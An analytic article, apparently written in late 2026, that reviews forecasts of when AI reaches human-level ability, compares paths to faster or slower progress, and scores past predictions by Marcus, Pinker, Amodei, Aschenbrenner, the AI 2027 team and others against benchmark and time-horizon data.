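For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil instead starts from the inputs the human brain needs to do them. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so learning to think like an adult takes at most about 10²⁴ operations. Companies passed that amount in a single training run around 2023. For most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

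Evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence, and physical limits imply that it used less than 10⁴⁵ operations of useful computation. Erdil estimated in 2025 that AI developers had already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. He assumed that they were equally likely to find such an algorithm within each factor of ten between that amount and 10⁴⁵. If the total grew a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halved this to allow for mistakes in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

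Erdil thinks the true chance is higher, because a company could use a worse algorithm and make up for it with more compute. The estimate is also sensitive to his assumptions. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the same thousandfold growth would cover 30% to 50% of the range before any discount for error.

The method also depends on a trend, because it assumes that total compute grows a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. If total compute only doubled each year, Erdil's final 10% would fall to about 5%. He extrapolates inputs instead of abilities, and the limits of inputs are easier to study. This helps with abilities that no benchmark yet measures, although it gives only a very rough date. The method does not always lead to early forecasts. When Patel interviewed Erdil in 2025 for *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil expected AGI in 2045 or later.

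### The three paths compared

Signs of a slowdown can appear in the inputs a year or more before capability changes. How soon a slowdown becomes visible in the capability data depends on how sharp it is. One strong release can raise the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points, enough to erase any smaller shortfall. The record usually rises 14 points a year. If it stopped rising, it would be five points below the trend after about four months. If the rate halved, that would take about nine months, and if the rate fell by 20% each year, nearly two years.

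| Path | Cause | Early signs | When capability data would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained or faster progress | New methods replace exhausted ones | Gains from a new kind of training appear before the old gains fade | Within about a year of the old method fading |
| Sustained or faster progress | AI speeds up AI research | Capabilities outpace compute at several companies, and AI does important research unaided | A lasting doubling of the rate would show within about four months |
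| Gradual slowdown | Budgets can't outgrow the economy for long | Spending and data-centre plans grow by a smaller percentage each year, perhaps from about 2028 | About two years after the slowdown begins |
| Gradual slowdown | New ideas get harder to find | Each improvement needs more experiments and more researchers | About two years or more |
| Abrupt slowdown | Reinforcement learning finishes catching up | It takes a large, stable share of training compute, and time horizons return to doubling every seven months | About a year |
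| Abrupt slowdown | Investment collapses | Companies cancel chip orders and data centres | Several months after the cuts, once models already in training are out |
| Abrupt slowdown | The current method reaches a ceiling | Several companies stall together while their spending still rises | Four to nine months |
| Abrupt slowdown | Governments or companies impose a halt | New rules or agreements, and gaps between releases | About four months after the last new model |

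## What forecasters predicted and how they fared

For years, forecasters have used trends, curves and estimates of inputs to predict AI progress, and some of their predictions can now be checked. Extrapolators and sceptics have both made large mistakes, and some forecasters were too optimistic about one year and too pessimistic about the next.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and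 3 among the public.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam gives about four hours for the same model.) In less than three weeks, the record had risen almost as much as the experts expected in eight months.

The forecasters' predicted rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies one doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. At the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the forecast would have been about 7.5 hours. But the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, so the next one and a quarter doublings would take at least three years. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. At one doubling every seven months from METR's May figure, models would reach eight hours in early 2027.

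An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2022 the institute asked superforecasters and specialists for the probability of various AI achievements. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the achievements that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. The specialists did better, but they also thought these achievements unlikely.

Forecasts based on inputs have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using the human brain as a guide, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, found that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each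 year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate produces about a fourfold gain and the actual rate a 243-fold gain. Her 30% figure came mainly from a study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

### What Marcus and Pinker predicted

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one. Alexander argued at the time that larger models would stop making such mistakes. GPT-4 came out a year later and could solve the trophy problem.

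Marcus has replied that later progress partly vindicates him. Companies gave their models tools that run ordinary computer code, and he had long recommended combining neural networks with such rule-based methods. This is a reasonable defence of his views on how to build AI, but not of his essay's title, because progress did not stop in 2022, whatever the method.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has had similar doubts since 2019, according to Alexander's reply to Pinker's open letter. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Models soon mastered such questions, so the expectation behind his doubt, that such basic failures would persist, was wrong. Models' time horizons have also grown exponentially since then, but Pinker did not mention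 time horizons, and ability has no natural unit, so his statement about exponential improvement is too vague to be strictly right or wrong.

Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. But in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he keeps his main argument that any intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

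Alexander replies that models which are better at one thing tend to be better at everything else. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between models' scores on any benchmark. That supports calling GPT-6 more intelligent than GPT-3, but the remaining 20% could include the abilities that AGI still needs. Alexander thinks those will also reach human level if AI keeps improving, though his reply doesn't include a date. He puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, since he thinks nobody has a good argument for progress stopping just short of human level.

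### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of 2025, or within two years. By both dates, no AI was better than the best people in every area.

Other early dates for AGI depend on how it is defined. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Dario Amodei said in 2023 that within two or three years a model might seem "like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. GPT-5, released two years later, arguably met that standard in written conversation. But it scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which covers many more abilities than an hour's conversation would.

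Amodei was more specific in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He now says that this happened at Anthropic and that people read too much into the prediction, but Zvi Mowshowitz calls the prediction "clearly wrong" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). In Patel's interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says that progress in general has gone as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a very wide margin for a forecast made only two or three years ahead.

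Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review from June 2026, marks this forecast as open because no AI had yet shown that it could carry out research from start to finish on its own. The review marks as wrong his expectation that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It also finds that AI companies' revenue was well below his projection.

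At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, nearly two doublings short. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model to pass eight hours.

After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He also predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, that rate gives a time horizon of about 10 hours by April 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The disappointing results of 2025 led him to a forecast that was probably too slow for 2026, although it is compatible with the low end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview,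 8.5 hours.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The forecasters included many numerical predictions for 2025 so that they could check their progress.

At the start of 2026 they found that these quantities had grown at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction separately gives a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the forecasters considered less informative about AI's abilities. One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The AI Futures Project had predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best models were at about 75% that August. Most of the scenario's descriptions were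 more accurate, such as that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. However, it gave the top company a lead of three to nine months, and the actual lead was no more than two months.

Marcus had called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. For 2025, at least, his description was less accurate than the scenario. A forecast that gets the direction right but predicts progress at one and a half times the true speed is useful, though the error grows over several years.

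The article also quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. *AI 2027* described a path that the forecasters found plausible rather than their median forecast, although its title made the two easy to confuse.

Kokotajlo's forecasts then moved in both directions.

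| Date of forecast | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario) | AI does all of a company's programming | March 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | The same | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the programming milestone as an AI worth more to a company than all its human software engineers. Replacing researchers is harder, so the change since April is larger than it looks from the dates.

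The forecasters had worked from METR's time horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) they also added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They extrapolate the speed-up, which is 0.5 if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, until it is large enough for AI to do the job alone. With this method they don't have to choose a time horizon that counts as full automation, but they need a good estimate of the speed-up, which is hard to get.

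Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic pointed to faster progress than forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the study that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model, which had replaced a scenario that was too fast for 2025, was too slow for 2026.

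### When extrapolation points to later centuries

Extrapolating from past progress has also produced some of the most distant forecasts. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, and hardly anyone had noticed progress speeding up. At that pace, a field that had come 10% of the way in 20 years would need another 180 years to finish, and one that had come 5% would need another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably two to four centuries away.

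This method has the advantage of asking specialists about the past of their own field rather than the future of an unfamiliar one. But it assumes linear progress. Suppose a field has come 5% of the way in 20 years, or 0.25 percentage points a year. If that yearly gain started to double every five years, the remaining 95% would take about 29 years instead of 380.

"Percent of the way to human level" also has no fixed meaning, since researchers have to guess how much work remains. At Hanson's rates, AI should have moved between 3.5 and 7 percentage points closer in the 14 years since 2012. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which tries to measure this distance, the best score rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. Hanson's forecast of centuries could still come true if the last few abilities prove very hard, but the slow, steady progress it relied on has ended.

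### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades, partly because they predict different things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) and interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The table compares these with the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the surveyed experts.

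| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date and probability | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Observed speed-up of research |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | Observed speed-up of research |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Progress in mathematics, observed speed-up |
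| Erdil | The same as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 | Limited inputs, doubts about feedback |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | The same |
| Surveyed experts | AI better than nine in ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 | Individual judgment |

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year. The experts also answered before the mathematical results and the METR study of the autumn. Of the definitions used in these forecasts, theirs is the closest to defining AGI as doing nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though it is somewhat stricter.

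The AI Futures Project relies most on the observed speed-up but combines it with several extrapolations. In one, AI could replace the best researchers by July or September 2027 if its judgment about which experiments to run, or "research taste", keeps improving at the recent rate. Another extrapolates how much faster researchers say they work with AI, and gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. The median is later when they also require a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

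Patel changed his mind within a few months, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics, from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel grants Toby Ord's objection that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He replies that AI companies need this less than mathematicians do, because they mostly need methods that improve training, whether or not anybody understands why, and persistent trial and error can find those.

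This is a good argument for expecting faster AI research, but a new training method is harder to check than a proof. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, while a training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one, so testing it properly can use a lot of scarce computing power. When Kapoor's team gave agents an open-ended research project, the agents also abandoned good ideas after poor tests, so they didn't show the kind of persistence Patel has in mind.

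Some of Patel's other evidence measures how much companies use AI. Over the summer of 2026, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of AI work a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are signs of confidence in the models, but by themselves they don't show how much faster research became. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agrees with sceptics that today's models cannot do all office work, because they are still poor at learning on the job.

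Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. He puts about 20% of his probability on the two years before 2029, but only about another 30% on the 11 or 12 years after that, up to his median. These forecasts are consistent only if most of the near-term chance comes from such a feedback loop. If the loop doesn't start soon, progress depends on inputs that cannot keep growing at their recent rate. Erdil expected AGI in 2045 or later when Patel interviewed him in 2025, so his median is now at least five years earlier too, if he means roughly the same thing by full automation.

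Current sceptics rarely give dates, and none of the positions described here comes with a probability that anyone could score in 2030. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will greatly extend what people can do and that society will adapt to it gradually, unless something like recursive self-improvement changes that. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is partly about how fast companies adopt AI, so it could be right even if AGI arrives soon. Pinker continued his argument with Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and Marcus and his colleagues still deny that today's successes amount to general intelligence.

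### How much the record can show

People remember striking mistakes better than ordinary forecasts. Alexander chose Pinker's least successful remarks to win an argument, and a critic could do the same to Musk. A fair record has to include every forecast a person made. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes such a record of its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so this 48% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how bold each prediction was.

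Asking many people the same questions in advance works better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of this kind. Some forecasts were too low and others too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, rose faster than the combined forecast. Kokotajlo overestimated progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks.

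Many outcomes also have the same cause, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent outcomes. In the 2022 contest, specialists gave the events that happened about 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. Four such events, if independent, would favour the specialists by about 40 to 1. If all four happened because AI in general progressed faster than expected, they would favour the specialists by little more than 2.5 to 1. A dozen correct forecasts about benchmarks in 2026 might likewise amount to one correct guess about the speed of AI progress that year.

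Agreement among forecasters can be misleading for the same reason. Mowshowitz notes that many moved their dates in November 2026 in response to one METR report, and thinks they should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies had already published. He puts the chance of an AI that can replace the best researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year unless companies slow down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

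Several of the AI Futures Project's methods also rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. If the true speed-up was 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80% share would amount to a speed-up of only about 1.24 times instead of 1.7, and the forecasters would lose much of their reason for the new dates. If it was three times, they would have moved their dates too little.

The institute's panelists revised their estimates less uniformly. Over nine months, 15% of them raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than one point on a ten-point scale, and 11% lowered it by as much. This variation makes their average less dependent on a single report, but it was also one reason they were slow to notice the speed-up of 2026.

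A good forecaster should respond to new evidence, so frequent revisions are not a fault in themselves. But Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both moved their forecasts later after slow progress in 2025, just before progress sped up. One year of data was a poor guide to the next, and the forecasts of November 2026 also rely heavily on about one year of faster progress.

Some of the new forecasts can soon be tested. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace the best researchers, the AI Futures Project will have been too early again, whereas Erdil's median date would still be 13 years away.
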